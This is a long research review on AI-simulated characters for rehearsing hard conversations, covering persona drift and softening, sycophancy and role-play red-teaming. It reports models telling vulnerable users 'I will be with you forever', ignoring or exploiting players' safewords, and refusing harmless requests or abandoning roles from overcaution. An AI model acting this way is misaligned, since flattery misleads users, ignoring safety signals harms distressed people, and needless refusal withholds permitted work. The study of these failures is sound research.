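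In early versions, the patients' manner faded to a neutral tone after four to six messages. The developers corrected this by describing mood and situation in more detail. The patients' refusal of therapy, however, was too persistent. Expert testers could not persuade them even with professional techniques for dealing with resistance. After ten exchanges and long explanations, the patients were repeating themselves in nearly the same words, which the testers found frustrating and unrealistic.

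The developers then added instructions for when the patient should yield. If the doctor explains how stress can cause physical symptoms, the patient wonders whether this applies to him and, when asked about therapy, says he "might be willing to try it". If the explanation is poor, he answers, "Therapy? I don't think that will help me at all." At a psychotherapy conference, 14 participants rated the authenticity of the accuser style at 3.8 out of 5, and 15 rated the rationaliser style at 3.7.

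The conditions may not have worked as intended. The patients were supposed to refuse therapy until the doctor had acknowledged their feelings. Five participants acknowledged the rationaliser's feelings, but seven suggested therapy to him, and the paper says he eventually accepted. If he accepted every time, at least two of them succeeded without meeting the condition. The paper reports no case in which a clumsy participant suggested therapy and failed to get the patient to accept it.

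So a rule can produce either fault, and what it depends on is important. If the rule counts turns, the character changes his mind for no reason the learner can discover. He can become sensitive to the learner's conduct if the rule depends on that instead, provided the model applies it. *When Clients Stop Following* (2026) similarly criticises simulators that follow a fixed course, because they leave the counsellor little room to try different strategies.

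A graded state, such as PatientAct's trust score, may be more natural than an if-then rule. In *ODRA* (2026), the model playing the therapist estimates the patient's resistance from 0 to 1 after each remark, taking the previous estimate into account. But even a score that changes gradually can change for the wrong reasons, for instance if trust rises whenever the therapist sounds polite.

Expert ratings cannot fully settle whether any of these clients is realistic. *The Average Patient* (2026) notes that existing benchmarks for simulated patients measure whether a transcript looks plausible to a rater, without comparing the answers with those of real people. The study compared individual questionnaire answers with those of real respondents who had the same total score, and found a difference that did not show in the totals. Researchers could use recordings of real counselling sessions to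 check simulated clients' sensitivity to advice and sympathy, as the WildChat study did for challenges and endorsements.

A character who never yields can be realistic. Some real clients never accept therapy, and Colin may never accept that Ruth is right. The early patients were unrealistic because they kept saying the same thing whatever the doctor tried. Even if Ruth never persuades him, Colin can go quiet when she mentions their mother, get angry when she brings up the unpaid loan, or soften his tone without dropping his request.

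If a developer does want Colin to give way, perhaps once his sister Ruth offers to ring the garage about instalments, three short scripts would test the rule. In the first, Ruth makes the offer kindly. In the second, she is just as kind but offers nothing. In the third, she makes the offer with contempt: "I'll ring your garage, since you can't manage a phone call." If Colin accepts the third as readily as the first, he is responding to the offer named in his instructions and ignoring how Ruth speaks to him.

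## How characters soften over a long conversation

A character's manner and position can soften separately. The early simulated patients that Bodonhelyi and colleagues built lost their manner but kept refusing therapy. Colin may start the call furious and end it calm but still asking for 900 pounds, or he may drop the request as well.

At least three processes could soften Colin. His opening instructions may lose influence as the conversation gets longer. The model may return to the manner it has when nobody gives it a character. Or it may accommodate Ruth, taking on her views or her tone. Any of these could produce the same gentle line in the fifteenth exchange. But fading instructions should affect Colin in any long conversation, even one about football, whereas accommodation should depend on what Ruth tells him.

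### Fading instructions

Language models use a mechanism called *attention*, which sets how much each earlier token influences the next one. It gives every earlier token i a score s(i) and turns the scores into weights that add up to 1:

weight of token i = e^s(i) / Σ e^s(j)

The sum includes every token so far, so each exchange makes the denominator larger. If all the scores were equal, a 400-token description of Colin would hold half of the total weight after 400 tokens of conversation and a tenth after 3,600. But trained models can keep giving high scores to the instructions, so the real decline may be much slower.

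In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) gave pairs of chatbots opening instructions and had them talk to each other. Models such as LLaMA2-chat-70B and GPT-3.5 drifted significantly from their instructions within eight rounds. The researchers attribute this partly to "attention decay", in which the instructions carry less weight as the conversation goes on. But each chatbot was also responding to another chatbot, so some of the drift may have come from the partner.

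Those models are old, but Leins and colleagues still found drift in a group of four that included GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. Repeating the whole persona during the conversation reduced the drift by only 35–38%. Fading instructions may be only part of the cause, or the repetition may have been too brief, because each reminder stayed in the model's text for a single reply.

Leins and colleagues also cite experiments in which models kept answering direct questions in line with their persona while their behaviour in free conversation drifted. So if a tester stops the call to ask Colin whether he is still angry, he may say yes even if he has been pleasant for ten minutes.

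Fading instructions can explain why a model loses a character, but not what it puts in his place.

### A vampire after a hundred questions

In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) looked at what replaces the character. They had seven models, from small open ones to Gemini 2.5 Flash, play eight fictional characters, including the vampire Lestat, the computer HAL 9000, the boastful Gaston, and Michael Scott, the manager from *The Office*. They told each model to stay in character and not to reveal that it was an AI.

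Each character then went through two kinds of conversation, each more than 100 rounds long. In one, an interviewer asked personal questions, such as where the character grew up. In the other, a user asked for help with ordinary tasks taken from real chats with AI systems, such as planning a four-day trip to Lyon or finding a shortbread recipe. The user's lines were the same for every model and character.

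The researchers cut each finished conversation at ten evenly spaced points, from no history to the full length, and asked the same test questions at each point. Any change in the answers therefore had to come from the preceding conversation. They reused conversations because running a new 100-round one for every test question would have cost too much.

The models became less faithful to their characters on every measure. Their replies showed less of the character's knowledge and style, and they referred more often to being a language model. The decline was greater when the user gave them tasks, even after the researchers adjusted for differences in the amount of text. The longest conversation filled less than three-quarters of the model's context window, so the models had not reached their length limit.

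The models also answered interview questions, and a judge model scored their answers on five broad personality traits. As the conversations went on, these scores moved away from the character's known personality and towards that of the same model with no persona. The characters' wording also became more like the plain model's. A program that looked for patterns distinguishing the two, such as Gaston's "Magnificent", found 41% fewer in the last round than at the start.

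Refusals changed in the same way. When asked how to stage a massacre for a television show, Gemma 3 27B initially answered as the character Mary Sibley, with advice about silence and "the lingering smell of blood". After 102 rounds, it refused to help "even for a fictional TV show". The characters generally refused harmful requests more often as the conversations went on, as the plain models did. But in the interviews, they also refused harmless requests more often.

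Larger models lost less of the character, though even the largest lost some. Luz de Araujo and colleagues suggest that as the conversation grows, the persona instructions have less effect, until the model's trained habits outweigh them and it returns to its default manner.

The results are strong evidence that characters return to the default, but weaker evidence that an opponent would soften. Nobody in these conversations argues with Lestat, and he has nothing to defend. The personality measure combines all five traits, so it doesn't show whether agreeableness went up. The conversations were also longer than 99.99% of those in WildChat, so a rehearsal of 15 exchanges would cover only the beginning of the decline.

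### Towards the assistant or away from it

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, seem to have found the opposite. In their conversations, models drifted away from the assistant.

They had three models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, answer the same 240 questions in each of 275 roles, from consultant to ghost. They also had each model answer as itself. For each role, they averaged the model's internal activations. The *Assistant Axis* is a difference between averages, like the user role vector:

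axis = average for the default assistant − average over the other roles

A reply's position along this direction shows how assistant-like the model is when it writes that reply. Roles such as reviewer, consultant and analyst lie near the assistant's end, while ghost, bard and hermit lie far from it. Llama's default state most resembled traits such as patient, diplomatic and supportive, and least resembled petty, sarcastic and flippant. An angry Colin would probably be at the far end.

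Other models then played users in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations for each of four subjects. The model under test received no opening instructions. It stayed near the assistant's end of the axis during coding and writing tasks, but drifted well away when the user talked through emotional problems, as in therapy, or pressed it about its own consciousness.

Much of the conflict between the two studies comes from their different starting points. A model with no instructions starts near the assistant extreme, so any large movement must be away from it. A model playing Lestat starts far from that extreme and has room to move back toward it.

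The kind of conversation also had a consistent effect across both studies. Tasks kept a model with no assigned character close to the assistant persona, and they made an assigned character fade faster. Lu and colleagues, for example, told Qwen to play a broker who sells inside information, which moved it far from the assistant persona. A question about the broker's background moved it further away, but requests for explanations, such as how a hobby trader should do research, brought it back. Qwen had answered the earlier unethical questions every time, but after enough of these requests it refused to help obtain a fake passport in half of the reruns.

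The two sets of findings still partly conflict. Lu and colleagues found that a user's latest message predicted much of the reply's position on the axis (53–77% of the variation) but little of the change from the previous reply. If only the latest message mattered, the characters interviewed by Luz de Araujo and colleagues should have lasted, because personal questions call for a character. They still faded, though more slowly than with tasks. Since the test questions never changed, the earlier conversation must also have had an effect. Lu's team measured activations, while Luz de Araujo's measured the content of replies, and only running both measures on the same conversations would show how closely they correspond.

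Ruth's call is emotional and contains few tasks, which may help keep the model from slipping into its assistant manner. But if she asks a practical question, such as "How would we even split a repair bill?", Colin may answer with a neat repayment plan, because the question resembles the requests that brought that manner back in the broker's conversation.

But moving away from the assistant can also make a model more agreeable. In one conversation, Qwen drifted away from the assistant as a distressed user withdrew from other people, and it promised the user, "I will be with you forever". In another, it told a user with delusions about AI, "You are a pioneer of the new kind of mind". Both replies are far more sycophantic than an ordinary assistant's. An emotional quarrel could likewise turn Colin into a devoted brother instead of a stubborn one.

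Lu and colleagues prevented such replies by stopping the model from moving too far from the assistant's end. This cut harmful answers by nearly 60% in role-based jailbreaks, without lowering the model's scores on tests of ability. The limit might also make it harder for the model to play a petty or bitter character, though they didn't test that.

### When two models argue

If a model accommodates the other speaker, two models in a debate should end up closer together. In *The Social Laboratory*, Reza (2025) ran debates on 362 controversial topics between two copies of Llama 3.2 3B, a very small model. One copy played an analyst who cared about evidence, and the other played an ethicist who cared about values. A neutral moderator supervised, and nobody asked the debaters to agree.

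Reza measured the cosine similarity between the models' final positions. It averaged 0.880 after three rounds and 0.892 after seven. Reza concludes that models naturally tend towards consensus.

The experiment supports this only weakly. The analyst and the ethicist had different ways of reasoning but no instructions to take opposite sides, so they may have agreed from the start. Two people who disagree about a topic also use many of the same words, so a program can rate their statements as similar. Four extra rounds raised the score by just 0.012.

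A second experiment used gpt-oss-20B and told both debaters to be contrarian. Across 100 topics, the debaters struggled to converge when the moderator was neutral and agreed more when the moderator tried to build consensus. So an instruction to disagree can still have an effect after five rounds, but a conciliatory participant can weaken it. Ruth may do this herself if she is practising how to calm her brother down.

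Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, ran a better test of opposed speakers by having two models debate a controversial proposal for 20 turns, with one assigned to support it and the other to oppose it. An *attractor state* is a pattern of behaviour that conversations settle into from different starting points. Ko and Geiping cite a well-known example from Anthropic, in which more than 90% of conversations between copies of Claude Opus 4 moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to near-wordless symbols. One proposed explanation is that each copy responded to the other's warmth with slightly more warmth.

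Ko and Geiping first had each model debate a copy of itself, to find out where its conversations usually end up. They then paired different models and measured how much closer together they finished:

contraction = 1 − (distance between them after debating each other / distance between their usual endpoints)

The distances are between numerical representations of the final replies. Across 17 pairs, the distance shrank by an average of 23.6%. It shrank by 68.0% between GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 nano, but did not shrink between Grok 4.1 and Gemini Flash. Partners also influenced some models more than others. On average, GPT-4.1 nano moved about two-thirds of the way towards its partners' usual endpoints, and Claude Haiku moved about a quarter of the way.

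Flattery was one of the things that spread between models. Models praised the other speaker or the conversation more when debating GPT-4o mini, Qwen 3.5 or Gemini Flash Lite than when debating themselves. Colin might also respond with praise when a person thanks him for his honesty, although these exchanges were all between models.

After each turn, the models also answered a questionnaire about the proposal. Gemini, GPT and Qwen tended to move towards neutral positions whichever side they were assigned, and GPT sometimes began as an opponent and became more supportive. Grok held its extreme position throughout, yet the numerical representations of its replies became more similar to those of its opponents' replies. This is a good reason not to treat Reza's similarity scores as a measure of agreement.

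Forceful language did not guarantee opposition either. When Nemotron debated itself, a judge model scored it 0.84 out of 1 for both intensity and agreement, and there were hardly any rebuttals. The furious Claude characters in the jersey dispute behaved in much the same way.

### What the model knows about the user

Besides making arguments, as a debate partner does, a real user reveals a good deal about herself. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) at MIT and Penn State tested whether this personal information makes models more agreeable. For two weeks, 38 students asked a chatbot whatever they normally would, sending an average of 90 queries each.

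The researchers then asked five models for advice on personal conflicts, using posts in which people ask whether they behaved badly. They counted how often a model found no fault with the poster. Each model answered under four conditions: with no context, with a student's conversations, with a short memory profile of the student, and with synthetic conversations unrelated to any student.

Memory profiles produced the largest increases in agreeableness in three of the models: 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT-4.1 Mini. Llama 4 Scout became 25% more agreeable with the full conversations but did not change significantly with a profile. GPT-5.1 did not change significantly with either.

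These differences help separate accommodation from fading instructions. A profile is much shorter than two weeks of conversation, so the amount of text can't explain its greater effect. But the synthetic conversations, which contained nothing about the student, also made Llama 4 Scout 15% more agreeable and Gemini 9% more agreeable. In Zewe's article *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable*, Jain suggests that the length of a conversation may sometimes matter more than its content.

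Content clearly mattered in a second test, in which two of the models explained political issues. Their explanations moved towards a student's views only when the model had correctly inferred them. In those cases, students rated the explanations about 0.25 to 0.5 points higher, on a four-point scale, for how well they reflected the student's perspective. In a rehearsal, Colin might similarly begin to describe the loans as Ruth does once she has explained her view of them.

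The models in this study answered as assistants and received all the context at once, so the results don't show agreement rising turn by turn. But Kelley and Riedl saw a similar effect in debate opponents, so a practice system that remembers Ruth from one session to the next may make her brother an easier opponent each time. GPT-5.1's results suggest, though, that some models can use such a memory without becoming more agreeable.

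### Anger and coldness, turn by turn

Researchers have seldom measured a character's anger or refusal at every turn, particularly in conversations with real people. The idea that an angry character calms down during a rehearsal is partly an inference from studies of models in other settings, such as being interviewed while playing vampires, debating, and giving personal advice.

Reani, Zhang and Tian (2026), in *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction*, come closest to measuring this softening directly. They told three models to be either sarcastic and cynical or cold and impersonal, then ran each through 100 scripted conversations of 100 turns. A judge model rated every reply from 1 to 7. The table shows the estimated change over the whole conversation.

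| Model | Sarcastic: negative emotion caused | Sarcastic: inappropriate communication | Cold: empathic language |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | −2.82 | −2.91 | +0.82 |
| GPT-4o-mini | −2.88 | −3.00 | +0.63 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −0.08 | −0.15 | +0.48 |

DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini started about three points nastier than usual but later lost more than half of that difference. Gemini started even nastier and barely changed. When told to be cold, all three grew warmer over the conversation. The sarcastic characters also softened more than twice as much in conversations about money, medicine or mental health as in those about entertainment, so role-played arguments about serious subjects may be especially likely to soften.

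If the decline is steady, a sarcastic DeepSeek would lose only about 0.4 points in a 15-turn rehearsal, which a learner might not notice. The scripts were fixed in advance, so the softening happened without a user rewarding kinder replies or reacting to cruel ones. A live conversation could speed it up or slow it down.

The judge may have exaggerated the trend. Reani and colleagues gave it human ratings of similar replies as examples, matched by persona, subject and stage of the conversation. If the late examples were mild, the judge may have rated other late replies as milder too. This can't be the whole explanation, since Gemini's sarcasm hardly changed under the same procedure. A larger limitation is that these characters were rude assistants who still had to help. They could become less rude, but they had no position to give up, so the ratings don't measure whether a character who wanted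 900 pounds would stop asking for it.

Hostile characters don't always follow this curve. Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Breakdowns in Conversational AI*, built difficult simulated users to test chatbots. In pilot studies where these users were given only a persona, some became hostile immediately and others stayed emotionally flat. They didn't develop believably in either direction, so the researchers had to write the escalation into the instructions for each stage, from mild detachment through blame to a direct challenge.

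Other characters change too early for gradual drift to be the cause. *PSI-Bench* (Hoang, Mehri and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated patients with depression with people in recorded conversations, most of whom were acting or had been recruited online. A model sorted each message by whether the patient was stuck in the problem, beginning to reflect on it, or showing real change. More than 40% of the human patients were still stuck at every point in the first 16 turns. The simulated patients were quickly moving on by about the third turn, and by the fourth their messages were becoming more positive. This happened with seven models and two ways of building the patient, and also when a different model played the counsellor.

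Three turns is very little time for instructions to fade. A more likely cause is a pull towards resolving problems, which would be present from the start. But counting turns may exaggerate how quickly the character softens. The simulated patients wrote between 64 and 319 words per message on average, while the human patients wrote 18. In three turns, even the tersest simulated patient had said as much as a human says in ten. A character who talks that much has more chances to reflect, explain himself and find a solution. Limiting Colin to one or two sentences per reply might slow his change of heart and also make him sound more like a man on the phone.

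## Refusing the role and breaking character

A model that softens Colin is still playing him, but sometimes it drops the character and speaks as an assistant, or declines to play him at all.

When Ruth asks the model to play Colin, her angry, manipulative brother, it might decline to write hurtful dialogue and offer to suggest ways to set boundaries instead. It might agree but attach a note to each of his lines ("Remember, this is only practice"), which softens every accusation. Or it might play him well until she hesitates, and then give her good advice that Colin would never give, such as "You could try naming the amount he still owes."

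The model can also stay in the scene and quietly remove the hostility. It keeps Colin's name, van and repair bill, but leaves out the guilt and the sneering. Ruth may not notice, because she gets no sign that the model has softened him. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company moved in September 2025 from plain refusals to "safe completion", in which a model gives as much of an answer as it safely can. This could make softened characters more common, since a partial answer in a quarrel might be a milder Colin.

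### An undead king with a safeword

*RoleFUZZER* (October 2026) tested what three models do when a player gives a hostile character reasons to stop being hostile. The name comes from *fuzzing*, which means testing software by running it on many generated inputs to find those that make it fail.

The character, an undead king named Lord Malachar, had four rules. He had to stay menacing. He had to stay in character, never admitting that he was in a game or discussing its rules. He had to keep violence implied rather than graphic, and his hatreds could not resemble real ones, such as hatred of a religion or an ethnic group. He also had to ease off immediately if the player gave a safety signal, ideally by pausing or toning down the scene while staying lightly in character. Players could give this signal by saying they were under 18 or uncomfortable, by asking to stop, or by using the *safeword*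 "lantern", a word agreed in advance that had no place in the story.

The researchers started from 32 scenes by Claude Opus 4.7 in which players bargain with Malachar, plead for mercy or try to redeem him. GPT-5-mini then invented players whose goals would put pressure on one of the rules, played them for up to eight turns, and checked that their messages sounded natural. It also rated each of Malachar's replies on all four rules as full adherence, a partial deviation or a clear breach.

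Each model went through 240 conversations in eight rounds. Between rounds, the planner looked for kinds of player behaviour it had not tried yet, and wrote new versions of the scenes that had caused the worst failures. These new versions made up 45% of the planned conversations at the start and 60% by the end. The percentages below are therefore probably higher than they would be with ordinary players. The method may also exaggerate the differences between models, because a model that broke character early then faced more scenes like the ones that had caused it.

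In the table, the first figure is the share of conversations with a clear breach, and the figure in brackets also includes partial deviations.

| Rule | Qwen3-32B | Gemma4-31B | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay menacing | 0.5% (17.0%) | 8.3% (39.9%) | 27.0% (73.0%) |
| Stay in character | 4.0% (10.5%) | 19.7% (41.3%) | 73.0% (77.3%) |
| Respect safety signals | 58.0% (85.5%) | 62.4% (83.5%) | 3.8% (35.7%) |
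| Avoid graphic violence and real-world hatred | 19.0% (60.0%) | 11.9% (64.7%) | 0.5% (26.5%) |

Haiku clearly broke character in 73% of conversations but rarely overrode a safety signal. Qwen almost never broke character, and in 58% of conversations it continued despite a safety signal or used the signal against the player. Gemma did the same in 62%.

When Haiku left the role, it usually left completely. Partial lapses, such as answering "as the AI antagonist", add only about four points to its total. Haiku more often lost some of its menace than all of it, with a partial loss and no clear breach in 46% of conversations.

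Haiku broke character mostly when players used controls from outside the story or stepped out of it themselves. If Ruth said, "Pause. Can you make him less reasonable?", she would be stepping out of the story, and it would be absurd for the model to answer as Colin.

This makes the 73% hard to interpret. A safeword is a control from outside the story, so a model that responds to "lantern" by asking whether the player is all right has arguably done the right thing, but the judge could still count it as a clear breach of the rule against acknowledging the game. Qwen and Gemma overrode safety signals in around 60% of conversations, so players must have given them often. The researchers don't report how many of Haiku's breaks followed such a signal. They also score each conversation by its worst reply, so a Malachar who breaks character for one sentence and immediately resumes the role counts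 the same as one who never returns to it.

The judging adds some uncertainty too. GPT-5-mini agreed with human annotators on 86.1% of its clear-breach judgements for Malachar, the lowest rate of the five roles in the study.

The failures came early, with Haiku clearly breaking the rule under test in its first reply in 14% of conversations, by the fifth turn in 36%, and by the seventh in 38%. When the planner took scenes where Haiku had broken character and changed the setting or how hard the player pushed, Haiku broke character again in 86% of the 42 new versions. Eight turns are enough to catch these failures, but too few to show whether Haiku would break character more often in a long scene, like the fictional characters that refused more and more over a hundred rounds.

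### Why the models failed in opposite directions

The researchers suggest that a model falls back on whichever trained habit the role conflicts with. For most roles, that habit is helpfulness. For Haiku playing a villain, they think it is caution, and they connect this with earlier Claude models' poor scores on villain roles.

Results from another of the five roles, a job interviewer, lend this some support. The interviewer had to assess candidates without revealing what a good answer was or coaching them. Qwen, which was so reliable as Malachar, clearly broke the assessment rule in 81.1% of conversations, for instance by writing the candidate's answer, and the rule against coaching in 44.5%. Haiku's figures were 19.0% and 5.5%. So neither model is better at staying in every role. Haiku might be more useful to someone rehearsing for an interview, while someone rehearsing to face a bully might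 find Qwen more persistent, though also less safe.

Three models are too few to establish the explanation. All of them ran with as little reasoning as possible. Haiku 4.5 is also small and more than a year old, so larger and newer Claude models may behave differently.

### When a role-play partner should stop

Nobody can practise against a partner who stops whenever the conversation gets tense, but one who never stops can hurt someone whose nerves have turned into real distress. Ruth can always close the chat window, which limits the harm, but a frightened person or a child may not think to do so.

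A model that leaves the role at the first raised voice will never ignore a safeword, but it will spoil rehearsals. If it never leaves the role, it will avoid that error but ignore safewords. As with resistance, the important quality is sensitivity, in this case to real safety signals.

In a role-played quarrel, Ruth might say "Stop it, I can't do this any more" to her brother, or she might mean it for the model. The *RoleFUZZER* figures combine plain requests to stop with uses of the safeword, so Qwen and Gemma may sometimes have treated a real request as dialogue. That ambiguity is less likely to explain any failure to respond to "lantern", because Malachar's instructions named it as the safeword.

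Those instructions also told Malachar to "stay in character at all times", and the models may have given that line more weight than the exception. Amazon's practice system has a similar rule. Taken literally, it would require the simulated employee to keep arguing with a manager who had started to cry.

*Deep Persona* (Dror, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2026) describes a more detailed set of instructions for characters used in training, which were tried out for assessing suicide risk. An expert first specifies what the character must never do or disclose. The prompt then forbids the model to break character, reveal its instructions or produce banned content, and it sets the conditions under which the scene ends. The model also counts the turns. A fixed ending gives the exercise a clear structure, but a learner who becomes distressed before then needs to stop immediately, so the ending conditions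 have to include one the learner can trigger.

A safeword is a fixed piece of text, so the program that passes messages to the model can look for it and end the scene without relying on the model to decide. The developer can then make the character as stubborn as they like. This would not catch a learner who expresses distress in other words, so the developer still needs a model to judge those cases, perhaps a second one that isn't playing a character.

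### Reasons for caution

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) points out that an assistant sees only the current interaction and rarely knows the user's full situation or what other safeguards exist. The model has only Ruth's words, so it can't see her hands shake as a trainer running a live role-play could. In the hardest conversations people rehearse, the other person has often already hurt them. For someone preparing to face a violent former partner, a convincing imitation might bring back the fear without teaching them anything.

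The user may also be a child, and children don't always give their age. People sometimes present a harmful request as part of a story, so a model cannot assume that what it writes will be harmless just because the setting is fictional.

These are good reasons to watch what a character says and how the user is taking it, but they don't justify refusing hostility in general. Colin needs to make Ruth feel guilty, and he can do that without explaining how to do anything dangerous.

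Real-world prejudice is a harder case. Malachar's rule against it makes sense in a fantasy game, which loses nothing by leaving it out. But a nurse who wants to practise responding to a patient's racist remark needs to hear something like one, so the same rule would be wrong for that training. The developer would have to decide how much prejudice the character expresses and which learners should hear it.

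### What developers' rules ask for

OpenAI's Model Spec is a public description of how the company wants its models to behave. It has a fairly small number of hard rules and a larger number of defaults, and users and developers can override only the defaults. The hard rules cover things such as catastrophic risks, direct physical harm and breaking the law. The policy against abusing the user is a default. For example, OpenAI says the model should generally agree when someone asks to be roasted. By the same logic, Ruth's request for a cruel brother should override the default against cruelty, provided the scene stays within the hard rules.

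The rules are stricter for teenagers. Since December 2025, OpenAI has wanted its models to refuse immersive role-play with users aged 13 to 17 if it is violent or sexualised or involves self-harm. The rule allows an argument about a loan, but a 15-year-old rehearsing a confrontation with a bully who threatens to hit people may come close to breaking it. OpenAI also trained GPT-5 Instant in October 2025 to recognise distress in users of any age, calm the conversation and point people towards crisis services where appropriate. In a rehearsal, the model would usually have to leave its role to do this.

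OpenAI revised the Model Spec on 29 October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes a reorganisation around five values, among them faithfulness to human intent and harm minimisation. According to the release note, reproduced in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, some defaults also changed. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found them similar in philosophy and in practice. The new version therefore probably gives a user's request for hostility about as much weight as the old one did.

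Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* serves the same purpose for the Claude models. Anthropic calls it the final authority on its vision for Claude, uses it in training, and warns that Claude's behaviour may not always match it. OpenAI likewise admits that its released models do not fully follow the Model Spec, partly because training can have unintended effects. So Haiku's 73% is not evidence that Anthropic wants its models to abandon villain roles. When a model refuses to play Colin, it may be following a rule, or it may have learned to be more cautious than its developer intended.

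It is also unclear how often models refuse a role or break character. *RoleFUZZER* tested a fantasy game with players designed to cause trouble. Neither OpenAI's explanation of the Model Spec nor its release notes give a refusal rate for role-play. There may be no published figure for hostile rehearsals with current models, but a company like Amazon, which runs its own practice system, could calculate one from its logs.

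## Methods that keep a character resistant

Once a developer has decided when Colin should stop, they still have to keep him difficult until then. The simplest methods change only the text the model receives, while the most demanding ones retrain the model. Several methods make a character more resistant but also less responsive to the other person.

### Giving the character something to fight for

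An instruction such as "be difficult" tells the model how Colin should behave but not what he wants. A fuller prompt would start with his goal, which is to get 900 pounds from Ruth by Friday, or half of it if she refuses the full amount. It would include what he stands to lose, such as a week's work and a regular customer, and his reasons to reject her answer, for instance that he has already repaid part of one loan and that life has always been easier for her. Last, it would specify when he yields. He might drop the request only if Ruth offers another way to get the van fixed without insulting him.

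*EIBench* (Zhu, Huang et al., 2026), a benchmark that tests how well models handle other people's emotions, gives an example of such a prompt. The character, Lin, has fallen out with a friend, Sam, and is messaging her closest friend, Wei, late at night. She wants Wei to agree that Sam was out of line and to either text Sam or drop Sam from a weekend plan. Failing that, she wants to hear that she did not overreact. If Wei tries to see Sam's side before acknowledging Lin's hurt, Lin escalates. If Wei suggests talking tomorrow, she takes it as a dismissal.

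Lin's second goal is useful because it lets her change what she asks for without giving in. Under another, cruder rule, she must not soften in the first three or four turns, whatever Wei says. This would prevent the sudden recoveries of the simulated patients with depression, who were moving on by about the third turn. But at first, a learner who finds exactly the right words gets the same reception as one who blunders.

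Instructions can also have too strong an effect. *MIMESIS* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier project, RealUserSim, in which hand-written directives led to exaggerated behaviour that varied with the underlying model. The same instruction to be stubborn might therefore make Colin firm with one model and ridiculous with another.

Instructions change other behaviors too little. Naous and colleagues told several assistant-tuned models to write like real users, with short messages, occasional typos and information spread over several turns. An AI-text detector still gave their messages a 0–3% chance of being human, compared with 90% for real users' messages. In another test, the assistant said it couldn't answer the user's question and offered to help with something else. GPT-4o, playing the user, stuck to the original question in only 71% of 2,000 trials, while the smaller GPT-4o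 mini did so in 89%. Colin's prompt should therefore specify what he does when Ruth changes the subject, or he may follow her.

### Anger and trust as numbers

EIBench's simulator uses two hidden scores, each from 0 to 100, to track how a character's feelings change during a conversation, which a prompt that describes Colin as angry doesn't do. The scores are labeled anger and trust in the simulator's prompt, but the first stands for sadness in scenes about grief and wariness in scenes about meeting a stranger. Both scores set the character's tone, whereas PatientAct's trust score determines which memories a client will share.

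Before every reply, the model writes a private reflection in five steps. It identifies what the character most needs and checks whether the other speaker addressed it. It judges how natural that speaker's message was, then whether it offered anything new or only rephrased an earlier point. It then decides how much the character's anger and trust should change, and chooses a tone to match.

The prompt limits each movement:

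- 1 or 2 points for a generic gesture or a small misstep
- 3 to 5 points for a reply that clearly addresses or mishandles the character's concern
- 6 to 8 points for one that really shifts the character's stance or provokes a strong reaction
- 8 to 10 points for rare extremes, such as an explicit insult or a breakthrough

A large improvement normally comes only after several good turns, and a tactic loses its effect after the second or third use. The model is also told, "Do not accept apologies or solutions too quickly."

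Suppose Colin starts with anger at 70 and trust at 30. The scores below are invented but follow these rules.

| Ruth says | Change in anger | Change in trust | Anger | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm sorry, I know this is hard." | −1 | +1 | 69 | 31 |
| "You lose work every day the van's off the road. I still won't lend you the money." | −3 | +4 | 66 | 35 |
| "You waste every penny you get." | +7 | −6 | 73 | 29 |
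| "That was unfair. You did pay some of it back in March. I'll ring the garage with you about instalments." | −5 | +5 | 68 | 34 |

Ruth's last line is her best, but it earns only a medium change because she attacked Colin a moment earlier. After four turns, he is 2 points less angry and 4 points more trusting than at the start. When his anger is above 60, the prompt calls for sharp, clipped replies and little credit for vague kindness, so he still sounds angry. Even if Ruth had earned 8 points in every turn, his anger would have fallen only to 38.

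In a published example, a customer demanded a refund 35 days after a purchase, past the company's 14-day limit. Before training on EIBench, one model repeated the policy in almost the same words each time, and the customer finished with anger at 91 and trust at 8. After training, the model acknowledged his frustration, found out that a missing feature was the real problem, and offered a credit and a fix request, and he finished with anger at 52 and trust at 58. The character can evidently respond to how the other speaker treats him.

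The simulated person is also hard to please. In scenes where he pressed for something the other speaker should refuse, all 15 models that Zhu and colleagues tested left him in a worse state on average than at the start. This may show that the models handle pressure badly, or that the simulated person is too unforgiving. To check the simulator, 42 people played the characters themselves, talked to two models at a time and chose the better one. Their ranking of the models agreed fairly well with the simulator's (correlation 0.82). But the simulator could rank the models correctly and still make the simulated person angrier with all of them than a real person would be.

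Zhu and colleagues did not run the same characters without the numbers, so it isn't clear how much of the characters' toughness comes from the numbers and how much from well-written profiles. They also acknowledge that the updates are noisy. A developer can at least have the program cap each change at 10 points, so that the limit doesn't depend on the model obeying it.

The bigger gap for Colin is that neither number records his position. He could become calm and trusting and still want the money, or he could agree while enraged. The developer would need a third entry for Colin's current demand, with its own rule for when it changes.

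### Correcting a character who is slipping

Another approach is to correct the character during the conversation. Leins and colleagues compared five ways to do this in 1,200 conversations of 28 turns each. Four models played a student with moderate or severe ADHD who tells a friend about the school day. After every four turns, a panel of the same four models rated the student's latest messages on 18 symptoms, for a total score between 0 and 54.

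Some students received their whole persona again, and others received two sentences telling them to remember it. Half of each group received this text on a fixed schedule, three times per conversation, and the other half received it whenever their score had moved about 4.3 points from its first value. The fifth condition used the same score trigger, but a separate model compared the 18 ratings with their first values and wrote two to four sentences about the behaviours that had drifted.

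| What the student received | Score after 4 turns | Score after 28 turns | Reduction in rate of drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 27.5 | 7.6 | – |
| Short reminder, on schedule | 26.9 | 10.9 | 22% |
| Short reminder, when needed | 26.6 | 10.6 | 27% |
| Whole persona, on schedule | 26.3 | 13.2 | 35% |
| Whole persona, when needed | 26.2 | 12.9 | 38% |
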